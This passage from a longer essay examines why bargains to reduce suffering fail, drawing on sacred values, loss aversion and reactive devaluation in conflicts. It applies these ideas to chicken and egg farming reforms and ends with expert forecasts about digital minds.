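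People do accept money for moral concessions when they don't regard what they are giving up as sacred. In 1987, the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 similar swaps since then. A farmer who uses a painful process only because it is cheaper should be as willing to change in return for money as the Bolivian government was.

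### Markets that outsiders want to ban

Bystanders can stop a sale even if the buyer and seller both want it. The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to prevent them. Kidney sales are a standard example. Almost every country forbids them, even though the patient and donor may both gain. According to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, about 90 per cent of people in Tetlock's research opposed markets in organs and adoptions.

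In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 US residents whether they would support paying kidney donors if it led to more transplants. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would bring. About 18 per cent had a moral objection to payment but would switch to supporting it if it brought enough extra transplants.

Participants particularly disliked the idea of patients paying donors directly. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, suggest that support depends partly on whether an institution can separate the payment from the decision about who receives the goods. For example, a public body could pay donors and give the kidneys to the patients who need them most. A bargain over suffering might likewise provoke less anger if a public fund paid everyone who gave up a painful process, instead of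 leaving activists to negotiate with each farmer. This could win over bystanders and people with mild objections, but probably not the absolutist settlers, who were angrier even when the benefit was peace.

### Things that can't be shared

Some parties would accept a settlement in principle, but what they want seems impossible to share. An issue is indivisible when the parties cannot, or will not, divide or share it. Two princes, for instance, can't each have the whole of the same throne. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could divide what they want and avoid the damage of a war. He considered three possible reasons: indivisibility, private information, and the inability to make binding promises.

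Fearon doubted that this explains many wars. The prince who gives way can take money or land instead, or the two princes can take turns or draw lots. Rulers in earlier centuries often bought, sold and partitioned territory, so he thought that if states now find this hard, the reason is probably their politics rather than the land itself.

Holy places are a harder case. Ron Hassner, another political scientist, argues that believers see a sacred site as a single whole with fixed boundaries and no substitute, so neither half of it nor a larger site elsewhere would satisfy them. But religious leaders can sometimes change the rules believers follow at a site. After Israel captured the Old City of Jerusalem in 1967, its chief rabbis ruled that Jews should not enter the Temple Mount, where Muslims worship at the al-Aqsa Mosque. The ruling reduced the immediate conflict over who could pray there,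 though neither religion gave up its claim.

A similar change of interpretation can reduce suffering directly. Some Muslim authorities allow slaughterhouses to stun an animal before cutting its throat, as long as it could have recovered from the stunning, while others forbid stunning altogether. Where the first view prevails, believers can spare the animal pain and still follow their religion, without anyone putting a price on the religious rule. If an outsider offered money for the same change, religious leaders might find it harder to approve.

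Stacie Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues that politicians often make issues indivisible while bargaining over them. To win support, a leader may claim that a territory belongs wholly to his people by right. If rival leaders make equally absolute claims, each can become unable to compromise, because his supporters would see any division as betrayal. On this view, an early bargain over suffering has an advantage because it can happen before anyone has built a movement around refusing to bargain.

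Political polarisation can have a similar effect. Pelc points out that as people sort themselves into two hostile camps, they begin to disagree about everything at once, leaving opponents fewer causes like the children's hospital to agree on. Each dispute then becomes harder to settle, even if nobody holds anything sacred.

Robert Powell replies in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility alone can't explain a war. Suppose two states want an indivisible prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 30 to each side on average, while tossing a coin for the prize is worth 50, so both should prefer the coin. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 30 from starting a war. Both sides can foresee this, and because they can't bind themselves to the result, neither trusts the other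 to accept it.

Powell's argument works for parties who only want the prize. Someone who regards a shrine as sacred may refuse to toss a coin for it, because by agreeing he would already be treating it as something he could lose.

### When the victims are what can't be sold

Sacred values can also protect victims. In the earlier example of 1,000 condemned prisoners, a party that wanted to torture all of them could sometimes buy permission to torture the 500 who would otherwise be spared. Someone with an absolute rule against torture would refuse any offer, so the 500 could not be traded away.

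Ordinary bargaining tends to leave the last 1 per cent of painful uses in place. A buyer who holds an absolute rule because every case seems intolerable won't accept that exception. If the seller's only alternative is no deal, the buyer's refusal may win a complete ban. It may also end the talks, and then the other 99 per cent would continue too.

The rule gives less protection when someone can present cruelty as a tragic choice. Defenders of torture often describe a prisoner who knows where a bomb is hidden, so the choice is between his pain and many innocent lives. Someone who would never hand over a prisoner for money might do it to save those lives. A rule that forbids weighing suffering against money may therefore need to forbid weighing it against lives too, which fewer people will accept.

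Absolute rules can also prevent their holders from helping. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, who think that values which resist trade-offs are rules about what people should or shouldn't do. A person can follow the rule "never take part in torture" while torture continues elsewhere, and may think that paying a torturer to stop would make them complicit. Suppose a ruler will torture 1,000 prisoners unless someone pays 5 units for each prisoner's release. Someone who wanted as little torture as possible would pay if they could afford it and didn't expect the payment to encourage more torture, but someone whose rule forbids any deal with torturers would refuse, and the ruler would torture all 1,000.

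Governments sometimes consider paying people to stop blocking a reform. In *Buy-in for Buyouts*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023) studied what Americans think of such payments in disputes over coal power and tax filing, and found that attitudes varied with party loyalty. These payments are mild compared with paying people who have committed atrocities.

Slavery is a closer comparison. In 1833, Britain's Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of its colonies and set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay for several more years. That same year, the new American Anti-Slavery Society declared that slaveholders should not be compensated, because paying them would concede that one person can own another. The British payment rewarded people for a terrible wrong, but it helped free about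 800,000 people without a war.

Besides the abolitionists' rule, a similar purchase in the United States faced opposition from slave-state politicians. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves gradually. Most of their congressmen turned him down.

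## Why are cheap concessions refused as losses?

People also turn down good offers when nothing sacred is at stake and they don't find the money insulting. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Whether something feels like a loss depends on a reference point, which is usually what a person already has. If one worker's pay rises from $3,000 a month to $3,500 and another's falls from $4,000 to $3,500, only the second feels poorer, even though they now earn the same.

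In a bargain over suffering, the reference point will often be whatever the parties are already doing. A farmer who has used a process painful to animals for years would experience giving it up as a loss, while someone still planning a farm would only miss out on a saving.

The starting point mattered in negotiations over nuclear missiles in Europe. In 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the missiles that the United States planned to station there two years later if the Soviet Union dismantled its similar missiles already in place. The Soviet government refused, since it would have had to destroy real weapons while the United States only gave up a plan. In 1987, when both sides had missiles in place, they agreed to destroy them all. Loss aversion may have contributed to the first refusal, but refusing also made strategic sense, because protests in Western Europe might have stopped the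 American deployment anyway.

### How much more do losses count?

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The blog Healthcare Economist (2024) compares this with two earlier reviews that found weaker effects. A review of 17 studies of gambles with money found a figure of 1.31, and a review of 33 studies of how shoppers choose between brands found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. In laboratory samples, about a quarter of people give more weight to gains than to losses.

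Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that the evidence doesn't show that losses, on balance, matter more than gains. In one of the best-known experiments, researchers give some people a mug, and those people demand more to sell it than others would pay to buy one. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), David Gal ran a version of this experiment in 2003 as a graduate student at Stanford. He got the usual result, but most of his subjects didn't seem to care about the mugs, and he began to suspect that they kept the mugs out of inertia.

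The meta-analysis doesn't settle this dispute, because someone who turns down a gamble may fear the loss or may just prefer to do nothing. In a bargain, a farmer held back by inertia might switch to a painless method if someone else arranged the change, but one who feared the loss would need more compensation the more he had to give up.

Kahneman did not expect loss aversion in routine trade. A shopkeeper who sells a pair of shoes doesn't feel their loss, because he was only keeping them to sell. Similarly, a company that uses a painful process because it is cheap may treat the extra expense of a painless one as an ordinary cost. Loss aversion is more likely to affect people who are attached to what they would give up, such as a family's way of farming or a nation's territory.

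### The same offer from an adversary

People may also value an offer less because an adversary made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. Lee Ross's chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) is the standard reference and discusses experiments he ran with Constance Stillinger and others.

In one study, researchers asked Americans about a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons and make further cuts over 15 years. When they attributed the plan to Reagan, 90 per cent thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides equally. That fell to 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts, and to 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The plan appears to have been Gorbachev's own. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) describes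 Gorbachev's proposal of January 1986 for nuclear disarmament by 2000. Deep cuts in both arsenals followed, so public suspicion of an enemy's offer doesn't always prevent a deal.

In another experiment, conducted while Stanford students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, students compared two partial measures. The university could immediately sell its shares in companies that worked with the South African police or army, or it could set a deadline and sell all the shares two years later if apartheid continued. Students were less likely to consider a plan the bigger concession when told that the university was about to adopt it. The immediate sale was judged the bigger concession by 69 per cent of students when neither plan was on offer, 85 per cent of those told that the university was about to set a deadline, and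 40 per cent of those told that it was about to sell immediately.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same effect in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli peace plan less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both liked a Palestinian plan less when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks even devalued a proposal attributed to their own then-dovish government, so the adversary can be a rival faction at home.

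More recent surveys suggest that the effect is common in civil and international wars. In 2015, Colombia's government was negotiating with the FARC, a guerrilla movement it had fought for 50 years. Matanock and Garbiras Díaz, in *Could Colombia's Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, report a survey that asked 1,390 people in the areas most affected by the fighting about a plan to give those areas more seats in the lower house of parliament. Support was 44.4 per cent when the survey presented the plan as part of the peace process, and 31 per cent when it added that the FARC endorsed the plan. The people surveyed would have gained representation, though some may have taken the endorsement as a sign that the FARC expected to win the seats.

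Zavadskaya, in *Russians Want Peace, But on Their Own Terms*, describes a similar experiment with 3,600 Russians in July 2025. Support for peace talks was 41 per cent if Russia proposed them, 31 per cent if the West did, and 29 per cent if Ukraine did. But supporters of President Putin were more favourable when Ukraine made the first move, probably because they took it as an admission of defeat. Dislike of an enemy also can't explain why support fell to 34 per cent when Putin himself made the proposal. Respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly.

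Distrusting an enemy's offer can be reasonable. He knows things about the deal that you don't, so if he likes it, there may be a catch. The bias is assuming that whatever is good for him must be bad for you. In a bargain over suffering, that assumption will often be wrong because the two sides care about different things.

### What happens to the price?

Suppose that a party loses 4 units by making a concession and receives 6 in return. It gains 2 overall and should accept. But if losses count double, giving up 4 feels like losing 8, and it will refuse. If it also values anything an adversary offers at only 70 per cent, it needs to receive 8 divided by 0.7, or about 11.4, to make up for an actual loss of 4.

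More generally, suppose a party gives up c by making a concession, counts losses λ times as much as gains, and values the adversary's offer at a fraction d of its worth. The smallest offer it will accept is then λc/d. The table applies this formula to a concession with c = 4.

| Weight on losses | Lowest payment, at full value | Lowest payment, at 70% of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 4.0 | 5.7 |
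| 1.31 (studies of gambles) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues) | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 9.0 | 12.9 |

A payment of 6 is enough at the lowest estimate of loss aversion, but only if the party accepts it at face value. The 70 per cent figure is a guess. In the Colombian survey, support for the plan fell to about 70 per cent of its former level when the FARC endorsed it, and the fall was almost the same among Russians who heard that Ukraine, not Russia, had proposed talks. But these surveys measured how many people supported a proposal, not how much each person valued it.

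These biases can leave much more suffering in place. In the earlier example of an economy replacing its painful processes, a buyer would pay up to 0.2 for each percentage point of painful uses replaced. The first 90 points cost 0.01 each and the next nine cost 0.1 each, so the buyer could replace 99 per cent of uses. If sellers demand almost three times what they lose, the price of those nine points rises to about 0.29 each, and the buyer stops at 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent of the painful uses instead of 1 per cent.

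The buyer may have the same biases. If it counts the resources it hands over double, and discounts the concession to 70 per cent of its real value because it suspects a trick, it will offer at most 35 per cent of that value. The two sides can then agree only if the concession is worth at least about eight times as much to the buyer as the seller gives up. In the earlier example, the minority valued an end to the pain at 8 and the majority could stop it by giving up 1.8. That ratio is only about 4.4, so the bargain would fail. A concession worth 100 times what the seller gives up would still go through if the buyer had enough resources to offer.

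### Refusing for good reason

Some concessions look small but put the party that makes them in danger. In 2011, Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of those released was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and helped plan its attack on Israel in October 2023. An Israeli could have opposed the exchange because freed prisoners might attack again, without giving losses more weight than equal gains. A concession can also signal weakness and invite further demands. If a party would give up something it values at 4 and then lose another 5 on average to further demands, its expected loss is 9, and it is right to refuse an offer worth 6.

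In March 2025, Israel stopped all aid from entering Gaza. It said that Hamas was taking supplies, which aid agencies disputed, and that it wanted Hamas to accept its terms for extending a ceasefire. Better monitoring of deliveries might have met the first concern, but the blockade was also a way to pressure Hamas, and letting food in meant giving up that pressure. This would have been true however a proposal to let aid in was worded, and whoever made it.

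One way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart is to see what changes people's minds. A psychological refusal should weaken when the same terms come from someone else or are worded differently, while a strategic refusal should weaken when accepting becomes less dangerous. By this test, Ukrainian opposition to a truce in early 2025 was largely strategic. Re: Russia (2025), a website that analyses Russian politics, reports a poll in which 62 per cent of Ukrainians called a ceasefire without security guarantees unacceptable and 32 per cent would have accepted one. Acceptance rose to 56 per cent if the ceasefire came with more military aid, 58 per cent with NATO membership and 60 per cent with European troops.

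Most Ukrainians also refused to give up land. Good Authority's *Ukrainians don’t think much of Putin’s ‘peace’ plan* (2025) describes a survey of 1,342 people that summer, in which only 15.5 per cent would accept the loss of territory that Russia had occupied since 2022. The researchers also used a method that lets people agree with a sensitive statement without revealing it, and the figure was still only 18 per cent. People may refuse because they think Russia would use the land to attack again, because the land is sacred to them, or because they can't bear the loss. The survey can't separate these reasons.

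In most bargains over suffering, the seller has less to fear from conceding. A farm that stops using a painful process doesn't arm anyone, so if it refuses a generous offer, the reason is more likely to be psychological. A regime that rules by terror has more to fear, like the armies in these examples.

### Who makes the offer?

A mediator can spare each side from accepting an enemy's proposal. In July 2022, Russia and Ukraine signed separate agreements with Turkey and the United Nations, but none with each other, to let ships carry Ukrainian grain across the Black Sea. The ships carried almost 33 million tonnes of food, but the mediators could not keep the deal attractive to Russia, which withdrew a year later, complaining that it had not received the promised help with its own exports.

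The arms-control experiment suggests how much a neutral source can help. Support for the plan was 46 percentage points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev than when it was attributed to Reagan, and attributing it to unnamed analysts closed 36 points of that gap. But Russians were hardly more supportive of talks proposed by the West than of talks proposed by Ukraine, presumably because they didn't see the West as neutral.

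American mediation in 2025 seems to have had mixed effects. Russia.Post reports that the share of Russians unwilling to compromise rose from 32 per cent in autumn 2024 to 42 per cent in March 2025, after President Trump began his efforts to end the war. PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, found that diplomatic summits in August 2025 increased Ukrainians' support for a negotiated settlement, especially one with security guarantees. The war was also changing during these months, so mediation may not fully explain either shift.

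### Exchanging at the same time

Prisoner exchanges avoid some of these problems because each side gets its own people back as it gives up the enemy's. In May 2025, Russia and Ukraine each released 1,000 prisoners over three days, although they agreed on little else. In the earlier example, a party that considers its loss of 4 and gain of 6 separately feels 2 worse off, because the loss counts as 8. If it considers them together, it sees a net gain of 2 and accepts.

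Exchanging in small batches also limits what either side can lose if the other cheats. In November 2023, Hamas released 105 hostages and Israel released 240 Palestinian prisoners, mostly in daily groups during a truce arranged by Qatar, Egypt and the United States. The truce collapsed after a week, but by then each side had got many of its people back. Israel later re-arrested some of the prisoners. Paying a farmer in instalments to keep using a painless method would limit losses in much the same way.

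### Changing the description

The wording of a concession can affect whether people accept it. Matanock and Garcia Sanchez (2017) report that Colombian peace terms were especially unpopular when presented as concessions to the rebels. Colombians narrowly rejected the full peace agreement in an October 2016 referendum, and the government then revised it and had Congress approve it. Negotiators who want to end a painful farming practice might describe the deal as a new investment in farming rather than a victory for activists.

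Better wording has limits, though. In the Ukrainian survey described by Good Authority, some people first read a real statement by President Zelenskyy that put saving lives ahead of keeping territory, but it made almost no difference to the concessions they would accept. Support for a vaguely described deal can also fall once people learn its terms. ExtremeScan, a research group that surveys Russians, cites polls in which 75 per cent of Russians would support a decision by Putin to end the war, but only 28 per cent would if it meant giving up territory.

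Warning people that they will lose even more without a deal can also backfire. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss was higher, at 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it. Someone who sees both agreement and refusal as losses may therefore refuse in the hope of losing nothing.

The divestment experiment suggests another approach. If an offer loses its appeal once the other side makes it, the buyer could list several deals and let the seller choose. The seller would then have less reason to think that the buyer had picked the stingiest one. People are also less suspicious of terms their opponents like if they understand that a deal will last only if neither side feels cheated.

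### Agreeing before the sides are known

Two parties may find it easier to agree before either knows which of them will have to concede. Suppose each has an even chance of being the one that will later depend on a painful process. That party would lose 4 by giving up the process and receive 6 in return, for a net gain of 2. The other would give 6 for something worth 10 to it, for a net gain of 4. Each party's expected gain is therefore 3. At this stage, neither has anything to lose yet, and neither has an enemy whose offer it might distrust.

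A party to an advance agreement may break its word when it has to give something up and feels the loss strongly, so the agreement needs either enforcement or payments that continue only while both sides comply. It is also too late for such an agreement on factory farming, because the farmers already know that they would be the ones to concede. But nobody yet makes a living from the painful software that Tomasik imagined, so an agreement not to build it would not take away anything people already have.

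## Who bargains for animals and digital minds?

An agreement not to build software that feels pain would protect beings who had no part in negotiating it. Like the animals that gained from Victoria's deal with Paul, these beings would need a proxy to bargain for them. A proxy can care about every victim equally, as Tomasik points out, but the proxy's resources don't grow with the number of victims.

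In the earlier example, a minority with 10 units would pay up to 8 to end a painful process that took 1.8 to replace. Suppose the industry grows until it hurts five times as many animals, and replacing the process takes 9. A minority that will still pay only 8 can't get a deal. If it cared enough to pay all 10, Nash's solution would set the price at 9.5. If the industry then doubled, replacing the process would take 18, which is more than the minority has, so no deal would be possible however much it cared.

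Forethought notes that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this. They also can't dismiss anyone who bargains for them and settles for too little, because campaigners answer to donors and members, and politicians answer to voters.

### What would it cost to hurt chickens less?

Factory farming is the largest existing test of the argument. People kill around 74 billion chickens a year, more than ten times as many as in 1960, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* (2023). Much of the birds' pain comes from being bred to grow fast. A meat chicken of the 1950s weighed just under a kilogram at eight weeks, while a modern one can weigh 4.2 kilograms. Its muscles outgrow its bones, so it may struggle to stand. Birds kept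 for breeding must live longer and would become obese on a full diet, so farmers sometimes feed them only every other day.

The researchers Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso have estimated how long chickens spend at four levels of pain. A bird can mostly ignore annoying pain, the mildest level. Hurtful pain is hard to ignore, but the bird can still eat and forage. Disabling pain is continuously distressing and prevents any enjoyment. Excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds. Only excruciating pain is clearly extreme suffering, though long periods of disabling pain might also count.

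*Impact of the better chicken commitment and the adoption of slower-growing breeds* (Schuck-Paim and Alonso, 2022) compares fast-growing birds, which reach 2.5 kilograms in about six weeks, with birds that take about eight. The table combines its figures with the percentage reductions that Our World in Data reports. The last column follows from the other two.

| Level of pain | Spared per bird | Reduction | Remaining |
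|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | 79 hours | 25% | about 237 hours |
| Disabling | 33 hours | 67% | about 16 hours |
| Excruciating | 25 seconds | 80% | about 6 seconds |

These are rough estimates, since nobody can measure a chicken's pain directly. If all 74 billion birds were fast-growing, twenty-five seconds per bird would add up to more than 58,000 years of excruciating pain every year.

In 2025, Cleo Verkuijl and her co-authors assessed the European Chicken Commitment in *Nature Food*. Companies that join this voluntary pledge agree to use slower-growing breeds and meet other welfare standards. SEI, the environmental research institute where Verkuijl works, says that each extra dollar spent per kilogram of meat can prevent 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. ZME Science gives the same range, but per bird, when the meat costs $1 more per kilogram. If a 2.5-kilogram bird yields about 1.75 kilograms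 of meat, preventing an hour of this pain costs between 1 and 12 cents, depending on which version is right.

If the reform added $1 per kilogram for all 74 billion birds, it would cost about $130 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world economy. *The 'sustainability gap' of US broiler chicken production* warns that if farmers slaughter the slower-growing birds at lower weights, they will have to raise and kill more of them. The change would also add about a kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of chicken, according to Sentient. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, that adds only 10 cents per kilogram, but environmentalists might still want something in return.

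Cage-free eggs should need an even smaller sacrifice. A leaked European Commission draft, described in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, estimates that ending cages and the killing of male chicks would raise production costs by about 0.3 euro cents per egg. Californians eat about 300 eggs each per year (NC State, 2022). At that rate, a European would pay about 90 euro cents more a year if producers passed on the whole increase.

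The actual increase may be larger. After California's first cage rules took effect in 2015, economists estimated that Californians were paying between 48 cents and $1.08 more for a dozen eggs, or 4 to 9 cents an egg. Europe has less left to change, because it banned the barest cages in 2012 and about two thirds of its hens are already cage-free.

### Voting for what they don't buy

In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the food economist Jayson Lusk discusses a puzzle about California's original ban on small cages for hens. In 2008, 63 per cent of voters supported the ban, yet 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, as Lusk notes elsewhere.

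*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this gap with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or 50, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. In the basic version of the experiment, about 80 per cent of those who had chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it. The gap therefore can't be due only to vegans, who vote against cages but don't buy eggs.

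Even when labels were clear, the share of people who voted for a ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of snacks bought, so shoppers' confusion about what they are buying doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap was also wider in small groups than in larger ones, which is evidence against free riding. A ban makes everyone else change too, so free riding should widen the gap in larger groups, where a ban affects more purchases. But even a group of 50 is tiny compared with an electorate, so free riding may matter more in a real referendum. Lusk and his co-authors were left with the possibility that people want different things as citizens and as shoppers.

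After a ban, 22 to 43 per cent of people who had bought a cookie stopped buying one, depending on the version of the experiment. Egg farmers fear the same loss of customers. Lusk recalls his co-author Glynn Tonsor describing the Californian vote as an "unfunded mandate", because voters required farmers to use methods that shoppers wouldn't pay for.

In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked more than 3,500 people how they would tackle various social issues. Most chose a combination of private donations and government action, but nearly 20 per cent would vote for a law without donating anything. These choices were hypothetical, so the share who would vote but not donate may be higher in practice.

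Even if voters' concern is weak, it can help animals when a rule applies to everyone. Dutch supermarkets did something similar without a law. *Differences and variation in welfare performance of broiler flocks* describes how, from 2014, they moved to selling fresh chicken only from slower-growing breeds, which raised production costs moderately. Shoppers no longer had to choose between chicken from better-treated birds and cheaper chicken. *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* traces the change partly to a welfare label that the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals introduced in 2008. According to Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens*, 55 to 60 per cent of Dutch meat chickens are now raised to such standards. The rest presumably go mainly to exporters, restaurants and food manufacturers.

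### What had campaigners won by late 2026?

Nine American states have banned cages for laying hens, according to the State Impact Center at New York University, and seven of them also ban selling eggs from caged hens. California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, also covers pork and veal from other states. The Supreme Court upheld it five to four in 2023.

Farmers who lost those votes took their case to Congress. In April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would stop states from setting housing standards for animals raised elsewhere. The vote was 224 to 200, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*. Pork producers cite a study that found that prices in California rose nearly 20 per cent for products covered by Proposition 12. Critics call this exaggerated and say that about 27 per cent of producers already comply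 without major disruption.

The provision, known as the Save Our Bacon Act, did worse in the Senate. The agriculture committee left it out of its June draft despite several industry campaigns (The New Lede, *Senate Farm Bill draft leaves out industry-backed provision*). In August, the committee rejected the whole farm bill by 11 votes to 10 (Smith, 2026, *Prop 12 battle continues as farm bill stalls again*). By 18 September, the committee had advanced a farm bill without the provision, though senators could still add it later (Vet Times, 2026, *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row*).

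Even groups that seek to speak for animals disagreed about the Save Our Bacon Act. The American Veterinary Medical Association supported it, arguing that Proposition 12 isn't based on science and limits vets' ability to decide what suits each animal. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, replied that the act would leave animals in cages too small to turn around in. Pigs can't choose which group represents them, though researchers can test which kind of pen pigs prefer.

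After 1.4 million people in Europe signed a petition to end cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose new laws by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline (The Brussels Times, *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*). In July 2026, the Commission published a livestock strategy promising proposals for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs in 2027. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* quotes a legal institute's warning that the strategy itself "creates no legal obligations".

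Eurogroup for Animals, which has 105 member organisations, says in *The EU’s Livestock Strategy* (The Brussels Times) that none of this would have happened without its movement. A campaign group has an interest in claiming credit, but it's hard to see who else would have campaigned for the hens for so long.

The leaked draft would give existing egg farms 12 years to convert, so conversion could last until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. About 135 million European hens, or 34.5 per cent of the flock, were in cages in 2025. If farms converted at a steady rate, hens would spend about 810 million more years in cages in total, compared with about 340 million under a five-year transition. Humane World for Animals' *12 years is too long* reports that campaigners welcomed the plan as a major step but called for a faster ban.

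A longer transition benefits the farmers but keeps the hens in cages longer. A proxy bargaining for the hens loses nothing by agreeing to it, and so may concede more than the victims would. Public money could shorten the transition. IEEP's *Phasing out cages in the laying hen sector* examines how EU farm subsidies for 2028 to 2034 could support the change. Of all these measures, subsidies would come closest to the bargain that optimists describe, because farmers would get a side payment for giving up a method that causes pain.

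Companies' voluntary pledges have had mixed results. On average, the companies in a survey by the charity Compassion in World Farming had completed 79 per cent of their move to cage-free eggs. But Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* says that catering companies have struggled to keep their promises on chicken, especially to use slower-growing breeds, and that many blame the cost. This fits the argument, since cage-free eggs require a smaller sacrifice than slower-growing chickens.

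### Was the bargain ever made?

Factory farming fits the first two premises of the argument well. Few people want animals to suffer, and reforms that would prevent much of the suffering would cost little compared with the world economy. Yet the suffering has continued for decades and grown enormously, so these two conditions aren't enough to prevent it.

A defender of the argument could reply that nobody has tried the bargain. Animals took no part in any negotiation, and their proxies never had enough money to buy out the industry. Spread across everyone on Earth, $130 billion a year is about $16 each. If only 2 per cent of people were willing to contribute, each would have to pay more than $800 a year, and about a third of the animals' disabling pain would remain.

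This defence preserves the argument's logic but makes it less useful. Democratic politics and markets already let people with different values trade, and the number of chickens killed each year has risen tenfold under both. Better contracts would make trade easier without giving animal advocates more to offer. Weak concern shared by most people is more promising, and the votes in California suggest that it exists there. That concern helps only if a law or a group of supermarkets turns it into a rule for everyone, and even then the majority may outvote the farmers without paying them.

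Weak concern can also achieve only a limited amount. Someone who would vote for slower-growing chickens might strongly oppose a ban on chicken. Reforms that require little sacrifice remove much of the worst pain, but ending it completely would require people to give up meat or accept a substitute.

### Will wealth and substitutes help?

Optimists expect both obstacles to shrink. Richer people can more easily afford to be kind, and the substitute could be the cultured meat Baumann mentions, which is grown from animal cells.

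So far, people have mostly farmed more animals as they have grown richer. The number of chickens killed per person has risen almost fourfold since 1960. If people's incomes double and they also eat twice as much chicken, paying for slower-growing breeds will take the same share of their income as before. Richer countries have adopted more of the reforms, but they also developed factory farming.

Technology, too, has both harmed and helped animals. Our World in Data attributes almost 90 per cent of the increase in chickens' growth rates between the 1950s and 1990s to genetic selection, which made meat cheaper and the birds' lives more painful. Hatcheries can now identify the sex of a chick before it hatches, so they no longer need to kill about 330 million male chicks a year in the EU. The leaked draft puts the extra cost at around 0.1 cents per egg and would end the killing in most hatcheries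 after five years.

Cage-free eggs are a good test of whether people will switch to a substitute. They taste much the same as other eggs and need no new recipes, yet NC State found in retail sales data that they made up only 14 per cent of Californians' egg consumption. A modest difference in price seems to put most shoppers off. Cultivated meat would probably have to match ordinary meat almost exactly in price and taste before most people chose it without a rule requiring them to.

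Singapore allowed the sale of cultivated meat in 2020 and the United States did in 2023, but producers have sold only tiny amounts. Plant-based meat is far easier to make, yet it made up only around 1 per cent of American retail meat sales in 2024, after falling from a peak a few years earlier. Italy, Florida and Alabama have banned cultivated meat, partly to protect farmers. A substitute that gives consumers what they want can still threaten producers, who may need compensation or a way to profit from it.

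If cultivated meat became cheaper than ordinary meat, most buyers would switch without a bargain. The animals left on farms would belong to people who valued real meat or traditional farming for its own sake, and those people would ask for the most in return for giving it up.

### Would anyone pay to protect software that might not feel?

Future computer systems may also depend on proxies. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible, and a 4.5 per cent chance that someone would create one by 2025, 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050.

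When asked to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040, participants expected the number of digital minds to grow very quickly. Their median estimates implied that within five years, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Participants disagreed about whether those minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

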